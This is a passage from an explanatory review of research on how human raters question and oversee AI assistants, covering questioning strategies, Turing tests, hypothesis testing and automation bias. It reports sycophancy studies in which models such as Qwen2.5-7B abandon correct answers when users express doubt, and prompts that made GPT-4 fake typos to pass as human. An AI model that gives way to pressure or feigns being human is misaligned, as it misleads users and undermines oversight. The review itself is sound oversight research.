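Bowman's participants thought it helped to combine several techniques on one question, resetting in between. But a list of techniques doesn't seem to be enough. Recchia and colleagues gave all their participants three of them as guidelines: ask for specific facts first, test each option as a true-or-false statement with resets, and request detailed reasoning. On average, those participants still scored below GPT-3.5 alone. A rater also has to base her next question on the last reply, which she can't do from a list alone.

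### Longer conversations and lower accuracy

Asking more questions was associated with lower accuracy in Recchia and colleagues' reanalysis of Bowman's MMLU data. Raters sent an average of 5.6 messages in conversations that ended in a wrong answer and 4.5 in those that ended in a correct one. In a second set of data from the same team, the averages were 5.8 and 3.6. In both sets, resetting the conversation at least once also went with lower accuracy.

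This fits Recchia and colleagues' suspicion that raters answered what they knew and deferred on the rest, which would keep many successful conversations short. A rough calculation shows how much deferring could add to their scores. If a rater either knows the answer or picks one of the four options at random, she must know about 43% of the answers to score 57.2% alone on MMLU. With the assistant, she gives those answers herself and accepts its answers on the other 57%. If the assistant is right on 57.2% of these, she scores 75.6% in total, close to the actual figure of 75.4%.

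The close match is partly luck. The assistant probably did worse on the questions raters couldn't answer, and raters can't always tell which of their own answers are right. Both would lower the total. But the calculation shows that the large gain on MMLU is not by itself evidence that the questioning worked.

Longer conversations may end in failure more often because harder questions lead to both. Someone who gets a clear answer straight away has no reason to continue, while someone facing a confusing question asks again and resets, and may still get it wrong. This is a good reason to doubt that the extra questions did harm, but it doesn't show that they helped.

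All four raters worked on the same 100 questions, so a further analysis could compare long and short conversations about the same question, which would remove much of the difference in difficulty. The tests that Recchia and colleagues report pool all the questions together. They also treat about 400 answers as independent, although only four people gave the answers in Bowman's original data, so the weaker results from that data are less certain than they look. An experiment that randomly limited some raters to asking a single question would settle the matter more directly.

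On QuALITY, by contrast, raters in Bowman's data sent an average of 4.5 messages both in conversations that ended in correct answers and in those that ended in incorrect ones. The second set of data showed no clear difference either. Participants probably did not know the stories beforehand, so they had fewer answers of their own to rely on, and they could check the assistant's claims against the text.

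The calculation about deferring also fits QuALITY less well. A rater who scores 48.6% alone would know about 31% of the answers and reach 72% by deferring on the rest, nearly five points below the actual 76.8%. Even 72% may be too high, because she would have found her own answers by skimming the story, and talking to the assistant leaves less time for that. On the other hand, asking for steps or quotations may have made the assistant more accurate. If it became as accurate as in the best-of-20 test, deferring would bring her to about 77%. Checking quotations may have helped raters on QuALITY, but we can't tell from these totals.

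### Questions that tell people from machines

Turing tests offer much more data on questioning. An interrogator exchanges text messages with a witness and has to decide whether it is a human or an AI. A rater's task is different, because the rater has to tell a right assistant from a wrong one, and a question that reveals an AI won't necessarily reveal a mistake. But both need a question that the two possible respondents would answer differently.

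For *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, Jones and Bergen (2023) ran a public Turing test online and classified interrogators' strategies in 783 games. Small talk was the most common approach, at 27%, yet questions about the witness's daily activities, its opinions or the weather were among the least likely to accompany a correct verdict. Interrogators did best when they wrote in a language other than English, tested the witness's sense of humour or asked about human experiences.

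In a controlled test with 500 participants, reported in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), each interrogator had five minutes with one witness. Interrogators judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time and real people to be human 67% of the time. They were right in about 60% of all games, but that rose to 75% when they asked about human experiences, 78% when they asked about logic or maths, and 80%, the highest rate, when they accused the witness of being an AI.

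The result for accusations shows why these figures don't measure how well a question works. An interrogator who makes an accusation is usually already suspicious, so the accusation may follow from a correct judgement without contributing to it. Jones and Bergen call their data purely correlational for this reason. The figure for logic and maths is also doubtful because it rests on a few dozen games at most, some of which may have been against ELIZA, a simple 1960s chatbot that could not have handled such questions.

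In both tests, interrogators most often explained their verdicts by the witness's writing style, including its spelling and tone. But style is easy to fake. GPT-4's prompt told it to use slang and make occasional spelling mistakes, and in the 2023 test, versions told to make more mistakes generally passed as human more often. Developers can also use the prompt to try to guard against other questions. The most successful prompt in 2023 told GPT-4 to be bad at maths and to know nothing about languages it was pretending not to speak.

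Newer models have made the task harder. UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans* reports that in a later three-party test, interrogators judged GPT-4.5 to be the human 73% of the time when its prompt gave it a persona, and much less often when it didn't.

In the most recent test, from Finland, Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, had judges send each question to a person and to ChatGPT 5.2 at the same time and compare the two answers. The judges made and explained 178 judgements in 36 games. They were right in 37% of them, wrong in 39%, and undecided in the rest.

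Segersven and Henttonen sorted the judgements by the reasons judges gave. They scored each group by subtracting the number of wrong judgements from the number of right ones and dividing by the total, so zero means chance and one means always right.

| Basis of the judgement | Judgements | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Known strengths and weaknesses of AI | 24 | +0.29 |
| Signs of a personal self, such as memories or tastes | 73 | +0.14 |
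| Physical presence in the world | 14 | 0.00 |
| Consistency with earlier replies | 9 | −0.11 |
| Style of language | 58 | −0.35 |

Judges who relied on style did clearly worse than chance. Segersven and Henttonen illustrate how colloquial language misled judges with a game in which the judge asked what advice the respondents would give to their ten-year-old selves. One answer recommended exercise and buying Bitcoin at 18. The other was casual and missing a comma, which the judge took as a sign of a human writer. The question invited a personal answer, but the judge looked at the punctuation. So the same question can be useful or misleading depending on which part of the reply the questioner focuses on.

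The positive scores are less certain than the negative one. Relying on what AI is known to do well or badly showed an advantage that narrowly missed statistical significance. The two researchers also disagreed at first on how to classify 39% of the judgements. Checking for consistency, the method closest to a rater's search for contradictions, showed no benefit, but it was used in only nine judgements, far too few to dismiss it.

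Looking for signs of a personal self did better than chance, but judges who tried it at least once were less confident in their final verdicts than those who never did. A questioner who chooses methods by how confident they make her feel might therefore drop one that works.

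## Questions as tests of a hypothesis

A rater can treat the conversation as a series of tests, choosing each question based on the last reply. She thinks of at least two explanations, asks a question whose answer would depend on which one is true, and adjusts her confidence in each. She stops when further questions are unlikely to change her decision. Raz and Kenett, in *The Psychology of Question Asking*, a review of decades of research, also treat questioning as a process that people repeat and revise.

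Suppose the assistant in the surgery example has recommended a scan. The man may be bleeding internally and have no time for one, or he may have something like an inflamed pancreas, which an emergency operation would not cure. If the rater asks why it is good practice to scan first, the assistant can give sensible reasons in either case. If she asks which causes of this pain also lower blood pressure, and how quickly each one kills, the reply could count against the recommendation.

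### Wason's number task

Intelligent people often fail to test their ideas even when testing is easy. Wason (1960), in *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, told 29 psychology undergraduates that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a simple rule. They tried to discover it by making up other sets of three numbers and writing down a reason for each. Wason told them whether each set followed the rule, and asked them to announce the rule only when they were highly confident. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order.

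Six students announced the correct rule first, 22 announced a wrong rule first, and one never announced any. One student tried 8, 10, 12, then 14, 16, 18, then 20, 22, 24, then 1, 3, 5. After hearing that each set followed the rule, she announced that the rule was to keep adding two. All her sets fitted both her idea and the true rule, so the answers could not show her that she was wrong. Trying 2, 4, 7 would have shown her, because that set follows the true rule but doesn't keep adding two.

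The successful students tried an average of 8 sets before announcing a rule, compared with 3.7 for those whose first announcement was wrong. Wason also checked each set against the reasons the student had written down so far. For every set that fitted a reason, the successful students tried an average of 1.79 that conflicted with one, compared with 0.24 for the others. Of the 22 wrong announcements, 18 still contained the reason the student had given for the first set.

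To rule out the idea of adding two, the student needed a "yes" from Wason to a set that broke it. A "no" to 6, 4, 2 was not enough, because someone who believed in adding two would also predict that answer. Similarly, a denial from the assistant tests a rater's view of a case only if she would not have predicted it from that view.

Some students changed only the wording of their rule. One announced that the middle number was the average of the other two, and Wason told her this was wrong. She tried three more sets with equal steps, two of them "to test this theory", and then announced the same rule in different words, that the difference between the first two numbers, added to the second, gives the third. A rater who rewords a question to an AI assistant may catch the assistant contradicting itself, but may still leave their own idea of the case untested.

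Wason told the students when they were wrong, an advantage most raters don't have when they settle on a wrong answer. Thirteen students announced exactly one wrong rule, and ten of them got the right one on their next attempt.

### When to ask for what one expects

Psychologists took results like Wason's as evidence of confirmation bias, a tendency to look for support for what one already believes. In *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, Klayman and Ha (1987) argued that much of this behaviour is a more reasonable "positive test strategy", in which people test an idea by looking at cases where it predicts a "yes". This differs from avoiding evidence against the idea, because the answer may turn out to be "no".

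Positive tests failed in Wason's task because the true rule was broader than the rules people think of. If the rule had been "consecutive even numbers", a student who believed in adding two would have needed a positive test, such as 1, 3, 5, to discover the mistake. Negative tests, meaning sets that don't go up by two, would all have got the expected "no". If the two rules only partly overlap, either kind of test can expose the error. The tester usually doesn't know which of these cases applies.

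But she can often estimate which kind of test is more likely to prove her wrong. Let *t* be the share of all cases that have the property she is trying to predict, and suppose her hypothesis picks out the same share. Klayman and Ha showed that:

chance that a positive test refutes it = chance that a negative test refutes it × (1 − *t*) / *t*

A rater might suspect that an assistant tends to get arithmetic questions wrong. If 100 of its 1,000 answers are wrong, 100 involve arithmetic, and 60 are in both groups, then an arithmetic answer she checks has a 40% chance of being right, which would count against her idea. One of the other 900 answers has only a 4.4% chance of being wrong, which would also count against it. Checking an arithmetic answer, known as a positive test, is therefore nine times as likely to show her that her idea is imperfect. Positive tests have this advantage because errors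 are rare, and the advantage reverses when errors make up more than half of all cases.

The two tests also find different mistakes. Klayman and Ha give the example of a dangerous infectious disease. Missing a case does more harm than treating a healthy person, so it makes sense to examine people who tested negative. A rater who worries about missing a harmful answer has a similar reason to check answers she thinks are safe, even though most of them will be safe.

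This calculation suits a rater who is learning where an assistant goes wrong. When she is judging a single answer, the more common mistake is to ask a question that gets the same reply whether her idea is true or false. Klayman and Ha discuss experiments by Mark Snyder and William Swann in which participants chose interview questions to find out whether somebody was an extrovert. Participants often chose "What would you do if you wanted to liven things up at a party?" Introverts and extroverts both accept the premise and give similar answers.

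Klayman and Ha blame the question's lack of diagnostic value, not positive testing. "Are you shy?" is also a positive test for someone who suspects introversion, but it separates introverts from extroverts. In later studies that offered more suitable questions, people mostly chose reasonably diagnostic ones, though they still preferred questions that would get a "yes" if their hypothesis was right.

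That preference is riskier with a sycophantic assistant. If an assistant says "yes" to 95% of a rater's true suggestions and 20% of her false ones, a "yes" should raise her confidence in a suggestion from 50% to 83%. If a more sycophantic assistant says "yes" to 70% of her false suggestions, the same reply should raise it only to 58%. She can reduce this risk by asking which cause best fits the symptoms without naming the one she has in mind.

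A small change to Wason's task suggests another remedy. Ryan Tweney and colleagues, whose experiment Klayman and Ha describe, told people that every set of numbers was either a "DAX" or a "MED". The DAX sets were in increasing order, and the MED sets were all the rest. People made even fewer negative tests than usual but solved the problem much more often. They now had two hypotheses, and they naturally tested each by trying examples of it. A rater could do the same by treating "operate" and "scan first" as two separate hypotheses and asking what she would expect to find if each were right.

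### How much information a question gives

Expected information gain puts a number on how good a test is before anyone knows the answer. *Question Asking as Program Generation* (2017) defines it as the expected reduction in uncertainty about the true hypothesis, averaged over all possible answers. The usual measure of uncertainty is Shannon entropy, in bits:

H = −Σ p(h) · log₂ p(h)

Here p(h) is the probability of each hypothesis. Two equally likely hypotheses give 1 bit of uncertainty, and certainty gives 0. For a question x with possible answers d:

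EIG(x) = Σ p(d) · [H before asking − H after answer d]

In the previous section's check for contradictions, for example, the assistant had a 75% chance of being right. It contradicted itself in 10% of the cases where it was right and 50% of the cases where it was wrong.

| | How often | Probability that the assistant is right | Uncertainty (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the check | | 75% | 0.81 |
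| After a contradiction | 20% | 37.5% | 0.95 |
| After consistent replies | 80% | 84.4% | 0.63 |

The average uncertainty after the check is 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.63 = 0.69 bits, so the expected gain is about 0.12 bits, or roughly 15% of the 0.81 bits of uncertainty the rater started with. The rater would gain all 0.81 bits from a question that perfectly separated right from wrong assistants, and nothing from a question that both answered in the same way.

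A contradiction leaves the rater less certain than before, since 37.5% is closer to 50% than 75% is, but it is the result that can save her from a mistake. She would undervalue this question if she judged questions by how sure she felt afterwards.

The average change in her belief is zero, because one time in five it falls by 37.5 percentage points and four times in five it rises by about 9.4. This holds for any test as long as the probabilities are right. If she is confident that her next question will make her trust the assistant more, she should either trust it more already or choose a question that could go against it.

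A question can be informative without affecting a rater's decision, so bits don't measure everything that matters to her. On two-option questions, this check raises her accuracy from 75% to 80%. With an assistant that is right 95% of the time, the same check still gains about 0.03 bits, but it prevents no errors because she should accept the assistant's answer whatever the result. In *Do People Ask Good Questions?*, Rothe, Lake and Gureckis (2018) use a second measure, expected savings, which counts the mistakes a question is expected to prevent.

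Deciding when to stop is harder, because a question may be useful only in combination with later ones. Suppose the rater's first check on the 75% assistant finds consistent replies, and her confidence rises to 84%. If a second, independent check found a contradiction, she would drop to 52% and still accept the answer. The second check alone cannot change her decision, but if a third check also found a contradiction, she would drop to 18% and reject the answer. A rater who considers only one question at a time will therefore sometimes stop too early, as some judges did in Michael and colleagues' experiment. Repeating the same check is unlikely to give independent results, so a different kind of question would be better.

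### Inventing questions and choosing among them

People might judge well which questions are informative, even though nobody does these calculations during a conversation. Rothe and colleagues tested this with a version of the game Battleship. Three coloured ships, each two to four tiles long, were hidden on a six-by-six grid, which allows about 1.6 million arrangements. The researchers could therefore calculate the expected information gain of almost any question about the board.

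In the first experiment, 40 people looked at 18 partly uncovered boards and wrote one question about each. They could ask any question that could be answered with a single word, number or coordinate. Rothe and colleagues discarded invalid questions and a few that were difficult to model, which left 605.

People asked sensible questions. Only 3% of their questions were about something the board already showed, and the questions suited the particular board, since they lost value when the researchers applied them to other boards. But people rarely asked the best questions. Almost half of the questions were about the size of the ships. Questions about the position of one tile of a ship, or of its top left corner, could be especially informative, but they made up only 8% of the total. The correlation between how often people asked a question and how informative it was averaged just 0.16 across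 the boards.

In the second experiment, 45 other people ranked six of these questions for each board. Their average rankings had a correlation of 0.89 with expected information gain. In a third experiment, 41 people received the answer to their top question and earned money for guessing the rest of the board correctly. The correlation there was 0.87. People were much better at recognising good questions than at inventing them.

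The contrast may be smaller for a single person. Averaging the rankings of more than 40 people removes many individual errors, and the researchers chose six questions that differed widely in quality or popularity, which made them easier to rank. Participants in the first experiment also had little reason to search for an outstanding question, because they earned a bonus for every question that followed the rules, regardless of how informative it was, and never saw an answer.

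The result nevertheless suggests giving raters a list of questions about the case in front of them, so that they only have to choose. Recchia and colleagues tried something similar in their second experiment, with questions written by GPT-4. But choosing is harder with an AI assistant than in Battleship, where participants could assume that every answer would be true. A rater has to judge both how much she would learn from a true answer and how a mistaken assistant would reply. For example, she might learn the most from a true answer to "Is the patient stable enough for a scan?", but an assistant that has wrongly recommended a scan will probably say yes.

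A rater may also lack a list of hypotheses to start from. *Asking the right questions about the psychology of human inquiry* (Coenen, Nelson and Gureckis, 2019) reviews the theory that people intuitively investigate the world as a good scientist plans experiments. The theory has succeeded in many areas of psychology, but it is harder to apply to inquiries that begin without a defined set of possibilities, where it may be impossible to calculate how useful a question would be. Battleship players know every arrangement the ships could have, but a rater without medical training may never think of a burst artery, so she can't ask a question to test for it. Her first questions may have to be broad, to give her hypotheses to test.

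A newer version of the game, in *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* (2025), comes closer to a real conversation. One player sees the whole board and answers questions, some of them ambiguous. The other decides over many turns when to ask and when to fire, so she has to weigh learning more against acting on what she knows. The player who answers is still supposed to tell the truth.

### Questioning an assistant that is usually right

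Recchia and colleagues used questions about surgery, law and Lojban to test whether people could question an AI assistant well enough to outperform it. They gave each of the 192 participants four questions on subjects that most would know little about, so that participants could not succeed just by answering what they knew and deferring to the assistant on the rest. The researchers predicted that participants would be more accurate after talking to GPT-3.5 than GPT-3.5 was alone.

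Participants were right 55% of the time before the conversation, slightly better than guessing, and 71% afterwards. They had learned a lot from the assistant but still scored below the 75% they would have reached by copying its direct answers. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

Participants distinguished between right and wrong answers to some extent. When GPT-3.5's direct answer was right, their average shift towards it would have moved someone with 50% confidence in that answer to 82%. When it was wrong, the average shift would have moved the same person to 69%. Some of this difference may have come from GPT-3.5, because it sometimes argued for the right option during the conversation after getting the direct question wrong.

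Half of the participants first read an argument for each option, so they had two rival hypotheses before they asked any questions. As the previous section described, these participants were more accurate when GPT-3.5 was wrong, but not clearly more accurate overall. Only those who had not read the arguments scored reliably below the assistant. Kenton and colleagues had found a similar pattern when weak AI models acted as judges. Seeing both sides helped those judges when the stronger model was wrong, but hurt them when it was right. Recchia and colleagues found no such harm with people.

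It is not entirely clear which model wrote these arguments, because the introduction to the experiment names GPT-4 while the description of the method names only GPT-3.5. If GPT-4 wrote them, some of the benefit may have come from a better-informed source rather than from seeing both sides.

### The 72 wrong answers that participants caught

Each participant faced one question that GPT-3.5 had answered wrongly when asked directly, and 72 of the 192 got it right. Recchia and colleagues read these participants' conversations and notes to find out how they did it.

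| How the participant reached the right answer | Conversations |
|---|---|
| Drew out contradictory information, combined replies to different questions, or both | 40 |
| The assistant supported the right answer and did not openly contradict itself | 20 |
| Learned nothing useful, even about the assistant's reliability | 6 |
| Seems to have entered the opposite of the intended answer | 4 |
| Already knew the answer | 1 |
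| Broke the rules by using an outside source | 1 |

The 40 conversations in the first row are the best evidence in this experiment that questioning can work. Participants who drew out a contradiction generally lost confidence in the assistant's answer. Some pieced the right answer together from replies to different questions, which is closer to testing a hypothesis. Recchia and colleagues count the two groups together, so we don't know how many participants worked out why an option was right and how many only lost confidence in the other one, which is enough to choose correctly when there are two options.

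These 40 are about 21% of the 192 wrong answers. The participants' skill at testing contributed little or nothing to the other 32 correct judgements, unless the wording of their questions had prompted GPT-3.5 to change its answer. Some of the 40 may also have been correct by chance, since a participant can find a contradiction, not know how to interpret it and still pick the right option.

Even 72 is low, because tossing a coin would have got about 96 of these 192 questions right. Participants began only slightly above chance across all the questions. If they also began near chance on these 192, the conversations changed more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

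Participants also rejected some correct answers. They kept about 82% of the assistant's 576 correct answers and rejected roughly 100, while catching 72 wrong ones. Recchia and colleagues did not analyse those 100 conversations in the same way. Some of these participants may have found a contradiction and drawn the wrong conclusion from it, and a few may have entered the opposite of what they meant. If contradictions were about as common in these conversations as in the 72, looking for them did not help much on balance.

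### Reasoning tests and the study's limits

If questioning is a form of hypothesis testing, people who reason well should be better at it. Participants took four tests after the main task, and scores on two of them correlated weakly with accuracy. The correlation was 0.25 for numeracy, the ability to work with numbers, and 0.15 for judging whether a conclusion follows from its premises. These would account for about 6% and 2% of the differences in accuracy. The other two tests, one of which measures whether people resist a tempting first answer, showed no clear relationship with accuracy. When Recchia and colleagues included numeracy and logical reasoning in their main statistical models, neither predicted the results.

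This is weak evidence that reasoning ability doesn't matter, because four questions are far too few to measure a person's accuracy. Someone whose true accuracy is 71% will get all four right about a quarter of the time and two or fewer right about a third of the time. That much luck would hide much of any real relationship.

The chance of a bonus made no detectable difference to accuracy either. Half of the participants knew that they could earn one if their questioning worked when a model imitated it. This may have been a weak incentive to answer their own questions correctly, because the bonus was distant and depended on how well their method worked on someone else's questions.

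Recchia and colleagues list several other reasons for caution. People recruited online vary in effort, and seven minutes may be too short to learn enough about an unfamiliar subject. Participants also had no outside source to check claims against, so they could compare the assistant's replies only with each other and with common sense.

The experiment also had no group that saw GPT-3.5's answer but could not ask about it. The 75% baseline is the score of someone who always accepts the answer, and real people who only read it would probably reject some right answers too. Participants scored below this baseline, but they may still have done better than they would have by only reading the answer.

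## Scepticism and knowing when to doubt

Scepticism is a general readiness to reject what the assistant says, and a rater can have a lot of it without having discernment, the ability to doubt wrong answers more than right ones. In Recchia and colleagues' study, participants caught 72 of GPT-3.5's wrong answers and rejected about 100 of its right ones. Telling them to be more suspicious would probably have raised both numbers.

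A sceptic who rejects 30% of answers at random keeps 70% of the right answers and catches 30% of the wrong ones. Whatever share she rejects, these two rates add up to 100%, so a higher total is a sign that a rater can tell right answers from wrong ones. For Recchia and colleagues' participants, the total was just under 120%.

Most raters have some idea of which answers look suspicious. Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology, treats this as a level of doubt that varies by answer. Wrong answers raise more doubt on average, but some right answers raise a lot and some wrong ones very little. The rater rejects an answer when her doubt passes a threshold. She is sceptical if that threshold is low, and discerning if her average doubt is much higher for wrong answers than for right ones.

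Suppose doubt follows a bell curve for each kind of answer, and the assistant is right on 750 of 1,000 two-option questions. The table gives the gap in standard deviations and the height of the threshold above the average doubt about right answers.

| Rater | Gap | Threshold | Right answers she rejects | Wrong answers she catches | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 1 | 2 | 17 | 40 | 77.3% |
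| Cautious | 1 | 1 | 119 | 125 | 75.6% |
| Suspicious | 1 | 0 | 375 | 210 | 58.5% |
| Cautious, more discerning | 2 | 1 | 119 | 210 | 84.1% |

The suspicious rater catches 210 errors, five times as many as the trusting one, but she also rejects 358 more right answers, and her accuracy falls far below the 75% she would get by always deferring. The more discerning rater catches the same number of errors and rejects only 119 right answers.

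The same model gives a rough estimate of the gap from a keep rate *k* and a catch rate *c*:

gap = z(*k*) + z(*c*)

Here z converts a percentage into the matching number of standard deviations on a bell curve. The gap was about 0.6 for Recchia and colleagues' participants. For Michael and colleagues' judges, it was about 1.4 with human consultants and 1.8 with GPT-4. The judges who faced GPT-4 were more suspicious but also better at telling right answers from wrong ones, probably because GPT-4 defended false answers badly.

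### When trust is the sensible default

A rater with no particular reason to doubt an answer should usually accept it. If an assistant is right 75% of the time on two-option questions, rejecting its answer lowers the rater's chance of being correct from 75% to 25%.

A strong enough specific reason for doubt can justify rejecting the answer. With two options, the rater should reject only if what she has noticed is more than *p* / (1 − *p*) times as likely from a wrong assistant as from a right one, where *p* is the assistant's accuracy. This threshold rises as assistants improve, from 3 for an assistant that is right 75% of the time to 19 for one that is right 95% of the time. The contradictions in the earlier example were five times as likely from a wrong assistant, so they justify rejection in the first case but not in the second.

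Levine makes a similar argument about conversations between people in his truth-default theory. People presume that others are honest until something triggers suspicion. Since most of what people tell each other is honest, this presumption is usually right, but it also leads them to miss many lies. On this view, a low catch rate isn't necessarily a sign of carelessness.

Levine's triggers for suspicion include a motive to lie, an incoherent story and a conflict with known facts. An honestly mistaken assistant may provide none of these, because it has no motive to lie, its story may be coherent, and the rater may not know the facts. So she may keep trusting it when she should doubt it.

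A rater who accepts everything also gives the developer no information beyond what the assistant's answers already contain. Her judgement adds to oversight only if she disagrees more often when the assistant is wrong than when it is right.

### Automation bias and the decision to stop checking

Automation bias is the tendency to defer to an automated recommendation instead of looking for information or weighing it independently. It goes beyond a sensible default because the person could find out more but doesn't. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, trace the concern to Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 "ironies of automation". Bainbridge pointed out that automating routine work leaves people to supervise the system but takes away the experience they need to step in when it fails. Later researchers found that people monitor a system less when it is reliable.

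Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI about times when they had accepted its output without evaluating it. Several had done so deliberately because the task mattered little or they were in a hurry. Others stopped checking after the AI had done well for a while. Some realised only afterwards that they hadn't evaluated the output. One began checking more carefully after an AI cited an article that didn't exist. A long conversation didn't necessarily mean that the user was thinking about the content. One participant described follow-ups that were mostly "yes", "no" and "this did not work, fix this".

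The researchers then gave 36 people six short programming tasks to complete with an AI coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had a mistake that made the supplied automatic checks fail, and in two it had a mistake that the checks did not detect. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality, but participants had to decide for themselves what else to question.

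Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden mistakes with a usable result. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed or failed to fix one, they rated their confidence that the code met the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5.

They had rarely stopped checking altogether. In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did something beyond running the required checks. The quality of the checking varied much more:

| What happened | Cases out of 71 |
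|---|---|
| Some checking beyond the required minimum | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the mistake | 35 |
| Recognised the mistake from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed the other two mistakes using less targeted methods. In 23 cases, they checked the work in generic ways, such as rerunning the supplied example or telling the agent to "check" its work.

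One task shows why generic checks failed. The code was supposed to add up a member's charges and subtract refunds, but it ignored the refunds. Testing a cancelled charge was sensible but couldn't reveal the problem. Testing a charge together with an equal refund, the programming equivalent of asking a diagnostic question, would have revealed it because the balance should have been zero.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden mistake and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't. Some of the extra time must have gone into fixing the mistake, so the difference doesn't show that slower checking finds more mistakes.

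A visible failure may have briefly made people more alert. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden mistakes when the task came straight after one with a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

### What a retreat is worth

A rater with a vague doubt might ask "Are you sure?" A sycophantic assistant may withdraw its answer in response even if the answer was right, so a withdrawal is useful evidence of an error only if it happens more often when the answer was wrong.

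Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, tested how several small, openly available models respond when a user doubts their answers. Qwen2.5-7B, one of these models, first answered 119 of 200 trivia questions correctly. When the user replied "I think that's wrong" and offered no alternative, the model changed 71 of its right answers to wrong ones and only 12 of its 81 wrong answers to right ones. Its accuracy fell from 59.5% to 30%.

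These figures leave out wrong answers that the model changed to different wrong answers, but they still limit how much a rater could learn when the model abandoned an answer. If the model had abandoned all 81 of its wrong answers, 47% of the abandoned answers would have been right. If the only wrong answers it abandoned were the 12 it corrected, 86% would have been right. Since 59.5% of the model's answers were right initially, abandoning an answer was at best weak evidence that it was wrong and may have been a sign that it was right.

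Suggesting an answer had a large effect, whether the suggestion was right or wrong. Qwen2.5-7B corrected 57 of its mistakes when the user stated the correct answer, but gave up 77 right answers when the user stated a plausible wrong one. A rater who asks "Isn't it the other one?" may therefore just hear her own guess repeated. Starting a fresh chat corrected none of the 81 wrong answers.

Newer and larger models vary a great deal. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) tested eleven models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They replayed the same conversation with and without a challenge from the user, to subtract the changes that would have happened anyway. They gave six of the models arithmetic problems with known answers.

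Under a mildly worded challenge, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave up wrong answers more often than right ones, by 65 percentage points. It often redid the calculation. Written working appeared in 15% of its replies when nobody challenged it and in 70% to 91% under most of the polite challenges, and about nine in ten of the replies with working ended with the right answer. When a user stated an opposing opinion, Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, gave up right answers more often than wrong ones, by 16.5 points, and 98% of its replies without written working changed to the user's view.

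When a model backs down under questioning, its retreat may be good evidence of an error or slightly misleading, depending on the model. A rater who doesn't know how her assistant behaves can at least check whether the new reply contains new working. She learns very little from a reply that only apologises and switches sides.

Rewording a challenge does not reliably keep a model from giving way. On moral questions, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini changed its verdict 38 points more often when the user stated the opposite view fairly confidently, but only 5 points more often when the user hesitantly disputed the answer. Haiku 4.5 showed the reverse pattern, changing its verdict more readily after the dispute than after the stated opinion. Across ten models, which ones gave way to an opinion barely predicted which ones gave way to a dispute.

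If a rater asks for the full calculation before disputing an answer, the model's backing down might be better evidence that the answer was wrong. In a smaller test with 21 arithmetic set-ups, Huang and Zhang placed either a correct or a flawed calculation in Sonnet 4.6's earlier reply and then disputed it in two ways. Sonnet 4.6 corrected the flawed calculation in 57% and 38% of its replies and abandoned the correct one in only 6% and 4%, so it was more than nine times as likely to back down when the answer was wrong. But including the flawed calculation also made it keep the wrong answer more often than stating the answer alone did, so the rater would see it back down less often, though each instance would be more informative. The benefit for correct calculations did not clearly replicate on new problems.

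A developer could try to train assistants not to back down, but *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) warns against treating every change of answer as a fault. It distinguishes giving in without new information from correcting a mistake when the user supplies relevant evidence. An assistant that never changed its answer would be useless to a rater who had found a real error.

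Tran found that, across four models, a single retrieved sentence containing the correct answer led to a correction in 90 of 111 cases, compared with 20 of 330 for a sentence that didn't contain it. A rater can rarely supply the correct answer, but if she has found a relevant passage, quoting it should help more than expressing doubt.

### Explanations that raise trust without raising accuracy

Conversation can also change a rater's trust when nobody pressures the assistant. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) studied conversational "explainable AI", which lets people ask about the reasons for a system's prediction. In the study, 306 people decided whether each of ten loan applicants was creditworthy. They first decided alone, then saw the prediction of an AI system that was right 70% of the time, and could change their decision.

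One group saw only the prediction. The others could also explore explanations, such as which facts about the applicant had mattered most or what change would have reversed the prediction. Some used a dashboard, some pressed buttons in a chat to ask preset questions, and some typed questions to a chatbot built on GPT-4.

| | Prediction only | Dashboard | Button chat | GPT-4 chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
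| Final decision agreed with the AI | 74% | 86% | 89% | 89% |
| Kept a right first decision when the AI was wrong | 57% | 29% | 23% | 11% |
| Accuracy | 62% | 65% | 67% | 63% |
| Average time for the whole session | 22 min | 34 min | 52 min | 62 min |

Participants who saw explanations agreed with the AI more often, but the differences in accuracy were small enough to be due to chance. Those who used the GPT-4 chat were about as accurate as those who saw only the prediction, but took almost three times as long. When the AI contradicted a correct decision, chat users nearly always abandoned it.

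Conversation explains only part of the over-reliance. The dashboard had already produced much of it, and the button chat was not reliably worse. A version of the button chat that reminded people of the facts they had first relied on did no better. Only the GPT-4 chat was clearly worse than the dashboard at letting people keep their own correct decisions.

He and colleagues suggest that the explanations made people overestimate how well they understood the AI system. It probably also mattered that participants mostly asked how the system had reached its prediction, which can be explained whether the prediction is right or wrong. Asking the surgery assistant why scanning first is good practice has the same weakness.

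### Showing evidence without the verdict

Jain and colleagues tested which parts of an AI assistant's output help human raters and which mislead them. Their AI rater searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about each claim in a sentence, and gave a verdict with a confidence score. Separate groups of human raters saw different combinations of these parts, and one group saw none. The human raters could not ask questions.

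The main comparison covered the 280 sentences on which the AI was least confident. The AI's verdicts were right on 60.5% of them. Without help, raters were correct on 71.3% of the sentences the AI had judged correctly and 61.5% of those it had judged wrongly. When raters saw the search results and quotations, but not the AI's reasoning or verdict, their accuracy rose to 79.3% on the first group, a statistically significant increase, and to 64.0% on the second, which was not significant. This evidence improved raters' discernment, because they agreed more often with the AI's right verdicts, which they had not seen, without agreeing more often with its wrong ones.

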